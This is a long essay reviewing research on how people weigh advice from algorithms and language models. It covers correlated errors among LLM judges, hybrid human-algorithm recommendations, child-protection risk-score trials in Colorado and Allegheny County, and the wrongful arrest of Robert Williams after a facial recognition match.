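Language models from different companies are not fully independent advisers, because they tend to make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

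Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure is also of little use for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. For those questions, the relevant figure is how often the models are wrong about the same cases.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To express how much independent evidence the panel contained, he used this formula, where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between the errors of two models:

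independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99%.

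Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models that judged other models' answers. The ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

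Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from a separate study. Part of the correlation between the models also comes from the events themselves, because he measured error as the difference between the forecast and what happened, and a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

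A majority vote also did badly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user wouldn't have known which one to believe and might not have known in advance which model was best overall.

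Many of the models in these studies are no longer the newest. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so there is little reason to assume that newer models' errors will be more independent. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but their agreement could still be much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Learning to discount shared errors

Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees had only a few facts about each case and couldn't answer questions. Language models can argue with a user, and their shared errors may sound more convincing. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered quiz questions with help from two AI agents. Agreement between the agents was a useful sign that they were right, but it could make errors worse when both were wrong. When the agents disagreed, teams were more likely to reject correct advice. This resembles the results with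 decision trees, though teams that discuss their answers may behave differently from people working alone.

The participants were also Japanese-speaking online workers who mostly judged unfamiliar American cases, with about 30 people for each combination of task and panel size. A judge or a loan officer would know more about the cases and have more time to ask why the advisers disagreed. But experienced professionals may not allow for shared errors either. The radiologists, for example, seemed to double count the AI's evidence.

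The experiment also gave people little chance to learn. Tsuchiya and Baba revealed the right answers after three practice cases, but they describe no feedback during the 50 predictions that followed. Even with feedback, a user would need to see many unanimous answers to tell a panel that is right 93% of the time from one that is right 76% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues cite other experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related signals as independent.

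People who learn that a panel shares errors might discount those errors, but they might also trust all AI advice less. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) proposes a model that separates the two reactions. One number describes how much a person recognises the overlap between her own information and the AI's, and another describes how much she discounts the AI in general. Researchers can estimate both by varying the amount of overlap. The same approach would work for panels, because people who had learned to discount shared errors would give less weight to unanimous advice from related systems but not from independent ones.

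Software could do some of the discounting before people see the advice. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to models with shared blind spots. The method was more accurate than a simple majority vote among three models. Established methods of combining votes were less successful in Kohli's work, closing at most 11% of the gap between his panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. Reweighting can reduce double counting, but it can't supply the right answer when every model has made the same mistake.

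## Recommendations made jointly by people and an algorithm

An organisation can combine the advice of several advisers so that people don't have to settle the disagreements themselves. For example, a bank could average a loan officer's estimate with a model's and show the manager a single figure, described as the work of both. The manager may trust that figure more than one from a model alone, but whether she should depends on what the loan officer added.

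People can contribute to a joint recommendation by choosing the data a model uses, or by checking each output before anyone acts on it, which is one form of human-in-the-loop system. A formula can also average people's estimates with the model's, and the result is usually called hybrid advice.

### When a human contribution improves the advice

Suppose the driver's app still has a precision of 4 and her own guess a precision of 1, so she should give the app alone a weight of 0.8. A taxi dispatcher, whose errors are unrelated to the app's, now averages the app's estimate with his own and gives her only the result. If his errors are typically the same size as the app's, the average has a precision of 8, and she should give it a weight of 8/9, or about 0.89. But if his precision is only 1, the average has a precision of 3.2, and she should give it a weight of about 0.76, which is less than she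 should give the app alone.

A simple average of two independent estimates beats the better one only if the variance of the worse one's errors is less than three times as large. The dispatcher's variance is four times the app's, so a simple average is less precise than the app's estimate alone. Giving his estimate a weight of 0.2 would still have raised the precision from 4 to 5. A weak human contribution can therefore help or harm depending on its weight, which the driver doesn't know.

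People who check outputs don't reliably improve them either. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues note in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that political institutions recommend human involvement to guard against wrong or biased automated decisions, but that research on its benefits is inconclusive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

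*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports better results from a test in which people looked for defects in California debt collection cases where the creditor had asked for a default judgment. Those who had help from a language model were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. This gives a judge some reason to prefer an assisted review to an unassisted one. But to decide whether a human label should make her trust an AI output more, she would need to know how the assisted reviewers compared with the AI working alone.

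### Early studies of mixed advice

Much of the early research came from medicine. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024) cites a 2019 paper by Longoni and colleagues in which people were more hesitant about AI healthcare providers than about human ones. An AI that supports a physician instead of replacing one might meet less resistance, because the patient still has a doctor who can consider her circumstances and overrule the AI.

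Kornowicz and Thommes cite older findings on doctors and other experts who use decision aids, and these are mixed. In one study, participants favoured physicians who did not use such aids. In another, from 2015, Palmeira and Spassova found that people preferred an expert's judgment combined with a decision aid to the expert's judgment alone. Both results concern how adding a machine affects trust in an expert, and adding an expert could affect trust in a machine differently.

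Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, studied forecasts of political events and of reoffending. People trusted algorithms quite readily compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew little about the algorithm or had been told that humans were just as good at the task. They trusted an expert and a computer together more than either alone. This is the main evidence that joint advice has an advantage, but most later experiments have not found the same advantage in how people use it.

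Waggoner and Kennedy (2022), in *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, asked 395 online workers to estimate how likely real defendants were to commit another crime within two years. The workers then saw advice labelled as coming from a judge with ten years' experience, an algorithm or the average of 300 earlier participants, and could revise their estimates. The advice was the same whatever its label.

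The effect of the label depended on how much participants liked to think and learn. For each extra point on a five-point scale of this trait, the algorithm's advice gained about 0.09 in weight relative to the crowd's, and the judge's gained about 0.05. Participants also read that computer scientists and criminal justice officials had designed the algorithm, so some of the weight they gave it may have reflected trust in the officials.

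Waggoner and Kennedy based some of the advice on COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, and chose the rest at random. They found no difference between the two. Participants evidently could not tell the COMPAS-based advice from the random advice. People in that position have little to go on except the label and their own first guess.

### Three descriptions of the same model

Kornowicz and Thommes tested whether human involvement in building a model changes how people use it. Their 216 British participants judged from 12 facts whether a patient had cardiovascular disease, and from 12 match statistics whether the home team had won a football match. They did 20 tasks of each kind. An AI system that used only six of the 12 facts gave advice whenever it disagreed with a participant's first answer.

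Some participants read that an algorithm had selected those six facts, others that an expert had, and others that both had. About half could choose the method for each kind of task, and the rest received one at random. In reality the six facts were always the same, and the researchers had used several algorithms to pick them, so any extra reliance on the "expert" model would have been a response to the description alone.

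| | Medical task | Football task |
|---|---|---|
| Chose selection by both | 47% | 49% |
| Chose selection by an expert | 37% | 28% |
| Chose selection by an algorithm | 17% | 24% |
| AI right when it disagreed with the participant | 53% | 69% |
| Participants switched to the AI's answer | 54% | 38% |

Participants liked the idea of human involvement, choosing the combined method 48% of the time across both tasks and the algorithm only 20%. But neither the description nor whether participants had chosen the method themselves significantly affected how often they adopted the AI's answer.

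A modest effect is still possible. Converted into percentage points, the estimates suggest that participants switched about 4 points more often when they believed that both an expert and an algorithm had selected the facts than when they believed an algorithm alone had. The margin of error is from about 3 points less to about 10 points more. Kornowicz and Thommes point out that participants could see which facts the AI used and judge the selection for themselves, so the description of who selected them may have mattered less.

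The kind of task had a much larger effect on reliance. Participants followed the AI more often on medical cases than on football, even though it was right barely more than half the time when it disagreed with them on medical cases, compared with 69% of the time on football. The published figures also imply that participants could not tell its good advice from its bad advice. In the football task, they switched to the AI's answer in about 38% of cases when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. In the medical task, both rates were about 54%.

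After seeing the advice, participants were right in 47% of these disputed cases, while the AI was right in 62%. Knowing who had selected the AI's data did not give them a way to tell when to follow its advice.

### Preferring a source and using its advice

People's preferences also differed from their use of advice when they forecast world events. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but preferred hybrid human-algorithm advice on both subjects when it was also offered. These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Its persuasiveness depended more on how far it was from a person's own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with that person.

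In these studies, too, the label did not reflect a difference in quality, because all the advice came from the combined judgments of a crowd (Himmelstein, 2022, *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*). People revised their forecasts only about half the time, although following the advice would have made them more accurate on average.

These participants received advice they hadn't asked for, but *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments in which forecasters chose an adviser before seeing any advice. They tended to choose hybrid advisers when they could, but they revised their forecasts no differently after hybrid advice than after other advice. Access to hybrid advice did not make them more accurate either. Charging for advice helped more, because people then asked for it more selectively and gained more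 accuracy when they did ask.

*The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing human experts, algorithms and human-in-the-loop systems. Participants expected the human-in-the-loop systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When the researchers stated how accurate each source was, people used the more accurate sources more, whether or not a human was involved.

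This can be consistent with Cillo and colleagues' other finding, that people who thought a source was more accurate used its advice more. That finding comes from comparing people who saw the same kind of source, and someone who thinks well of any adviser may both rate it highly and follow it. A label that raises everyone's expectations slightly could still have too small an effect on behaviour to detect.

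The way researchers ask can also produce a gap. A person choosing between three advisers can compare only their descriptions. Once she has made her own forecast and seen a specific figure, she can judge whether that figure is plausible. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that this difference in method might explain why some forecasting studies find the opposite of others. Aydin and Malle, in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, similarly distinguish between assessing the content of advice and evaluating its source. In their surveys, AI advice was as persuasive as human advice.

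Professionals also use algorithmic advice more than their stated opinions suggest. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, who said they were sceptical of algorithms. Yet when they forecast reoffending, they used an algorithm's advice more than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. In sentencing decisions, the algorithm's advice influenced them as much as a judge's but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's.

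Telling people that a recommendation came partly from humans may address a distrust of algorithms that people voice more often than they act on. People do underuse good advice, but largely because they favour their own judgment, and learning that someone else contributed to the advice doesn't change that.

Involving users may work better. Kornowicz and Thommes cite experiments by Cheng and Chouldechova in which people were less averse to an algorithm if they could choose how it was trained or adjust its output, though letting them change its inputs made no difference. They also cite a field experiment by Kawaguchi in which workers were more receptive to an algorithm's advice when it took their predictions into account.

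### Whether the label is information or advertising

A manager can reasonably trust a model's output more because an experienced loan officer reviewed it. The officer may have caught a typing error in the application or noticed that the borrower had just lost his job. If officers regularly catch such problems, a figure labelled as reviewed is more likely to be accurate, and the manager should give it more weight.

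On the other reading, the label makes people feel that someone responsible has looked at the case, whether or not that person improved anything. A system still counts as human-in-the-loop if an officer approves 200 outputs an hour. If the label leads the manager to check the figure less carefully, the review could do harm even without changing any outputs.

In the experiments with identical advice, the human label alone had little effect on whether people used the advice, at least among online participants making low-stakes judgments. So far, then, there is only weak evidence that any mention of human involvement will make people follow bad advice. The experiments can't show that trusting the label is irrational, because participants couldn't know that the advice was the same, and in ordinary life a reviewed recommendation may often be better.

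The effect on choice is better supported and could matter more in an organisation. The official who buys a system is usually not the one who uses it. She may pick the hybrid version because she expects it to be more accurate, as Cillo and colleagues' participants did, and pay for reviewers who add nothing. Asking the supplier for the model's accuracy on the same cases with and without its reviewers would protect her better than a description of the process.

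Language models make that question harder to answer. When a person and a chatbot write a recommendation together over several drafts, nobody may be able to tell what either would have recommended alone. There seems to be little research on how a third person weighs such advice. The court study measured how well people worked with a language model, but not how much a judge would rely on the result if she knew how they had produced it.

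### What the merged figure hides

Suppose the bank's model gives a borrower a 90% chance of repaying and the loan officer gives him 30%. The average is 60%, the same as if both estimates were 60%, but the manager should treat the two cases differently. When the estimates are this far apart, either one may reflect decisive evidence, and a phone call to the officer could settle the matter. When both are 60%, neither reflects strong evidence, and the manager might do better to ask the borrower for more documents.

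Averaging can also understate the confidence justified by two estimates that agree. If repayment and default start out equally likely, and the officer and the model each use independent information to estimate an 80% chance of repayment, the combined estimate should be well above 80%, but the average is still 80%. Multiplying the odds would avoid this mistake, but it would count the credit report twice if the officer and the model had both relied on it. The manager can't check for either problem if she sees only the final figure.

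The AI's share of the merged figure matters just as much. If half of the figure comes from the AI output and the manager gives the figure a weight of 0.4, the AI output has a weight of 0.2 in her decision. It would have had a weight of 0.4 if she had seen it alone and treated it the same way. So when people rely equally on hybrid and purely algorithmic advice, averaging in a human estimate reduces the AI's influence even if nobody decided to reduce it. The reduction is roughly right if the officer is as accurate as the model and has independent information, but it is a mistake if he mostly guesses.

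A manager may also count her own estimate twice if the recommended figure already includes it. If the figure gives equal weight to her estimate and the AI's, and she then averages it with her original estimate, her estimate gets a weight of 0.75 and the AI's gets 0.25. Including workers' predictions in the advice may make them more receptive to it, as in Kawaguchi's experiment, but they need to know that this has been done.

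Merging also makes it harder to learn which source to trust. Someone who sees only merged figures can find out that the combination was wrong, but not whether the error came from the officer or the model. People don't always draw the right lesson from separate advice, though. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies, with 1,351 participants, of how people learn whom to believe when advisers disagree. In the first, experienced participants favoured the option that was better most of the time, even when its occasional failures made it worse on average.

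Berger and colleagues' study gives good reason to hide some disagreements, because a fixed rule handled them better than people with AI advice did. The bank could let its formula decide most loans and show the manager both estimates only when they are far apart. It could then compare her decisions on those loans with what the formula would have decided, and stop showing her the estimates if the formula did better.

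## Risk scores beside case files in child protection

A child protection team often has only minutes to decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Agencies in the United States handle about four million of these reports a year and can't visit every family. The team works from the caller's account and the family's records, and in some places it also sees a risk score from a statistical model. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered using predictive models in child welfare.

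A score based on a family's past isn't enough to decide whether to investigate. In Colorado, for example, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if it has never heard of the family, and it should not investigate a family with a long record if what the caller describes isn't abuse or neglect under state law.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a risk score in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Their sample included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, heard each new report read aloud, looked up the family's records and talked until they all agreed. About three quarters of discussions took less than 15 minutes. The teams sent an investigator in about 30% of cases.

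Teams could see the scores of only some families, chosen at random. The score ran from 1 to 20 and ranked each child's risk of going into foster care within two years. That risk was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Workers could look up nearly all of the model's data themselves. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

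Every team had the case file, whether or not it also had a score. The trial therefore measures what the score added to the file. It can't show how much weight the same workers would have given the score if they had seen it alone.

### Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment

An agency finds maltreatment mostly where it looks, so Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state to measure harm. They chose six kinds of visit in advance and counted those that happened more than 30 days after the report. The 95% confidence intervals in this table follow from their published standard errors:

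| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | −28% to +3% |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | −43% to +2% |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | −36% to +13% |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 7.9 | −44% | −88% to +2% |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | −82% to +12% |
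| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | −71% to +40% |

All six kinds became less common, but each interval includes zero. Grimon and Mills combined them into one index of harm, which fell by 0.050 standard deviations (interval 0.001 to 0.099). The interval barely excludes zero, and they had not specified the index in advance. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

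Much of the improvement was among the children with the most hospital visits. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or roughly 20 fewer children. Grimon and Mills had not planned this analysis either.

The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. In January 2025, Grimon and Mills reported that injury-related hospitalisations had fallen by 6 percentage points, or 29%. The February 2026 version reports the 21% reduction shown in the table, or about 3 fewer admissions per 100 children. The reduction is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

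Two checks make it less likely that something other than the score caused the improvement. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so parents don't seem to have stopped seeking care. In some cases a technical problem kept a team from seeing a score it had tried to view, and those children did no better than the control group.

### Effects on different groups of children

Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had more harm-related hospital visits than other children. With it, the estimated gaps shrank by between 55% and 82%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The clearest result was for girls, whose gap of 0.09 standard deviations shrank by 0.07, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.01. Earlier versions of the paper tested all four gaps together and reported strong evidence that they had changed, but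 that result came from a software error, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children. Access to the score shrank this gap by about 40 points, with a confidence interval from 5 to 75. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and one of the groups in this comparison had just 23. The change was not significant in the version of the test that Grimon and Mills had preregistered.

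### How the score helped teams that didn't follow it

Harm fell, but not because teams investigated more high-scoring children. The investigation rate hardly depended on the score, whether or not teams could see it, and the overall rate stayed the same. A researcher who measured reliance by how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the workers ignored it.

Teams with the score nevertheless seem to have chosen different children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, although the confidence interval just includes zero. Investigators also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had no score. The confidence interval for this increase is 1 to 9 percentage points. The investigators did not normally know the scores, so they had no obvious reason to look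 harder for injuries.

An accurate high score can be a poor reason for another visit. Suppose two children both score 18. An investigator visited the first last month, and the caller repeats the same complaint. The second has a new bruise, and her mother's partner has just moved in. Both may be at high risk of going into foster care, but a visit is more likely to help the second. In the trial, the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. The team had to judge whether an investigation would reduce the risk that the score predicted, so they could be right to give the score little direct weight.

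Grimon and Mills think the score freed workers from piecing together the family's history and let them pay more attention to the new allegation and other facts the score didn't contain. To test this, they used a statistical model to sort the notes teams wrote during their discussions into 131 topics. The model was only slightly better than guessing at predicting whether a team had access to a score.

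They also counted words they expected to become more common. When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The first result was not quite significant at the 5% level, and the second was.

These counts are weak evidence for a shift towards the new allegation. The list of time words also included "history", "past" and the name of the record-keeping software, so notes about old records would have raised the count too. The screen showed a separate score for each child, which alone could have prompted workers to mention siblings. The notes are also only summaries of what people said.

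The pattern of benefits fits the explanation somewhat better. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Workers with a confusing file would gain most from a summary of it. But the children in these cases were also at greater risk, so there was more harm to prevent.

Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to think about the family's past. Giving a third group of teams a short written summary of the family's history, without a score, would have helped separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the number.

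### Agencies where workers followed or dismissed the score

A second randomised trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a more direct effect. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a score beside the usual records, children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. A score can therefore help whether or not decisions follow it.

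In another Colorado county, workers mostly discounted the score when it disagreed with them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County about 207 reports, some of which had a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said it relied too much on the past or lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases where workers changed a decision because of a high score.

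Workers can often reasonably disregard a middling score, because it is weak evidence either way. It is harder to judge whether they are right to discount a score that conflicts with their own view. A detailed allegation can rightly outweigh a low score. But every score lacks context, including those that match the workers' view. If they object to the missing context only when a score conflicts with their view, they are favouring their own opinion, as people generally do when given advice.

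### Comparison with the score alone

Grimon and Mills argue that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. The trial had no group in which the score decided, because the law doesn't allow that, so they had to estimate what would have happened:

1. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30%, which kept the number of investigations the same.
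2. If the team had made the same decision as this rule, they used the child's real outcome.
3. If the team had investigated a child but the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without the visit. This assumption favours the rule.
4. If only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of values for how much harm a visit prevents.

Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score had slightly better results than this rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since the third step favours the rule, a near tie is some reason to keep people involved, though it doesn't prove that people and the score together were better than the score alone.

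An agency could instead let workers decide most cases but require an investigation when the score is very high. Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom teams had not investigated. Later harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams had no access to the score, but only 0.1 above it when they did, so a mandatory rule would have had less harm left to prevent when teams had access. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant.

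The rule would also have sent investigators to Hispanic and low-income children more often than the teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a similar score in August 2016 and later discovered that some of the scores shown to workers were wrong, because database queries had sometimes returned zero when a family had a relevant record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study whether workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones.

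The researchers compared the score shown on the screen with the score the model gave when they later reran it with corrected data. Suppose one family should have had a score of 17 but a fault reduced it to 12, and another family's score of 12 was correct. Workers who relied only on the score shown would be equally likely to investigate either family. If they are more likely to investigate the first, other information must have influenced them.

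De-Arteaga and colleagues analyzed 11,802 reports from before and after the score was introduced. They left out cases in which workers had no choice, such as allegations that the law required them to investigate. When the displayed score was from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. Among the investigated cases, the agency then offered services in more than half of those with a score that was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that workers had good reasons to investigate the cases with scores that were too low.

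Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the case got a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. Workers investigated 57% of the cases that should not have been flagged, somewhat below the 66% for all flagged cases. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates.

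The type of error may explain part of this difference. When the model missed a family's history, a worker could find it by opening the records. She could recognise an overestimate only by noticing that something was missing from the file, which is probably harder.

A worker who never looked at the score would also investigate more of the cases where it was too low, because those files contained more signs of risk. But the workers as a group did not ignore the score. After it was introduced, the investigation rate for cases that deserved a flag rose from 58% to 71%, although the overall rate stayed at about 45%. They may have relied on the file when it was clear and used the score mostly when the file was unclear.

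The study also can't show how much the other information helped, because all of the workers had it. It counts a score as right if the model would have given that score with correct data, but such a score could still be a bad prediction for a particular child.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) re-examined the fault with regression analysis in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that workers had a slight tendency to follow wrong scores when a supervisor had to approve a decision not to investigate, but appropriately overrode most wrong recommendations. Racial and socioeconomic disparities were also much smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been if decisions had followed the score alone.

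### Training, knowledge of the inputs and group discussion

These workers had advantages over most participants in laboratory experiments. Workers in the Colorado trial learned from examples beforehand why they shouldn't decide on the score alone. The Allegheny workers could check the original records, and many had made these decisions for years without a score. A participant who sees an AI's answer about a stranger's income has no comparable experience and usually can't check the answer.

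The Colorado workers also knew that the score summarised the family's history and left out the allegation, so they knew where their own judgment was most needed. But knowing what a system uses isn't always enough. The radiologists who gained nothing on average from AI predictions knew that the AI had seen only the X-ray, and they still seem to have counted the image twice. This may be because the X-ray was the main evidence for both the radiologists and the AI, while in Colorado only the workers assessed the allegation.

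Teams in Colorado could also have double counted, by reading about a family's earlier reports and then treating a high score as separate confirmation. The investigation rate was flat, so there is little sign that this happened often.

Group discussion may have helped, since one worker can notice what another has missed. But teams discussed every family, with or without a score, so the trial can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the score. Grimon and Mills found no clear difference in overall benefit between larger and smaller teams, although some disparities narrowed more when larger teams used the score. Team size wasn't randomly assigned, so these findings are tentative. Judges, by contrast, have varied widely in how closely they follow risk scores.

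The experience of judging cases without a score may be the hardest advantage to preserve. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced hotline workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had started before the tool was introduced. Novices may be right to give a good score more weight than experts would, but this could leave an agency with fewer people who would notice the next fault in the tool. The agency could test this by asking new workers to judge some old cases from the file alone and others with a score it knows to be wrong.

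## Facial recognition matches confirmed by witnesses

Police who use facial recognition often collect their other evidence after the match, whereas in child protection most of the other information exists before the model gives a score. The match can then affect what the police find. For example, a detective may put a photo of the man found by the search into a line-up and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. If the witness picks him, the two pieces of evidence may not be independent, because the search returned him for his resemblance to the culprit and the witness may have picked him for the same reason.

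### How a search finds a lookalike

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a frame from a security video. Software compares the face with every photo in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. The investigator then sees a list of candidates, with the highest score first.

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) explains that a facial recognition score isn't the probability that two photos show the same person, and that even the top candidate may be the wrong person. Some systems list only candidates above a minimum score, so they may return nobody. Others can return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on such a list is innocent of the crime.

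A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more people who look like him. Suppose that one in every million photos of other people resembles the probe image as closely as a photo of the culprit would. A database of 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of containing such a lookalike, while a database of 49 million would contain about 49. The best match in a huge database can therefore look convincing and still be wrong.

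Accuracy also depends on the image and the person. King cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the best algorithms were up to 99.99% accurate on 12 million mugshots under ideal conditions. The institute also found that false positive rates were often 10 to more than 100 times higher for some demographic groups than for others. King's research linked darker skin to more false positives, though King couldn't fully explain why.

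People who check the candidate matches that an algorithm picks also make many mistakes. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) cites an experiment in which people compared a face with eight candidates chosen by an algorithm and were right less than 70% of the time.

### Robert Williams's arrest

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The city's police sent three stills from the security video to the Michigan State Police. In March 2019 an analyst there searched about 49 million photos, including arrest photos and photos from current and expired driving licences.

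The probe image was poor. King, who wrote his report for Williams's lawyers, estimated that the face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Software companies had told him that false matches become much more likely below 35 pixels between the eyes. The cap and shadows also hid part of the face.

The analyst's system used two search programs, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photo of Robert Williams came ninth on one list. He wasn't on the other list, and a separate FBI search returned nobody. His current licence photo was also in the database, but neither program listed it.

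King thinks the program that missed Williams entirely was probably too old to handle such a poor image, so its result means little. The absence of his current licence photo is more informative. If Williams had been the thief, both photos would have shown the thief, yet the program that listed the old photo ranked 243 photos above the new one. That didn't rule him out, because software can miss a true match, but it was a reason for doubt.

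The analyst selected Williams's photo and found several features consistent with the thief's. She also recorded that she couldn't properly see the thief's hairline, ears, eyebrows or jaw, among other features. A supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it. The report to Detroit warned in bold letters against treating the result as a reliable match. Nobody in Detroit's intelligence unit compared the images themselves before passing the result to the detective.

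In July 2019 the police showed six photos to a security contractor who worked for Shinola, and after seven minutes she picked Williams. She had seen the theft only on video. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023), also written for Williams's side, notes that she looked at a still from the video while she compared the photos. So she was repeating the comparison that the software and the analyst had already made. She also knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect, and the lead detective, who knew which photo showed him, stayed in the room.

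Kovera treats the seven minutes the contractor took to decide as a warning sign, because accurate witnesses usually decide within seconds. But the research on decision times mostly concerns people who identify someone from memory, whereas the contractor was comparing pictures. The way the police selected the photos is a stronger reason to doubt her answer.

The detective requested an arrest warrant in August. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his application left out information that would have alerted the magistrate to weaknesses in both the match and the line-up. The ACLU represented Williams, so this is one side's account.

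Police arrested Williams at his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. A few days later the detective concluded that he wasn't the man in the video, and prosecutors dropped the charges. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* quotes the prosecutor, who apologized and said the police investigation had not justified the case.

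### Why the line-up added so little

A line-up contains one suspect and several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who guesses will usually pick a filler, and the police will know she was wrong. A facial recognition search removes much of this protection, because it selects the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. In Williams's case the fillers came from photos the police had saved, so Kovera thinks he was very probably the closest match of the six.

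In an experiment that Kovera cites, participants compared a person standing in front of them with ten photos. When his photo was included, 67% picked it, and when it wasn't, 38% picked somebody else's.

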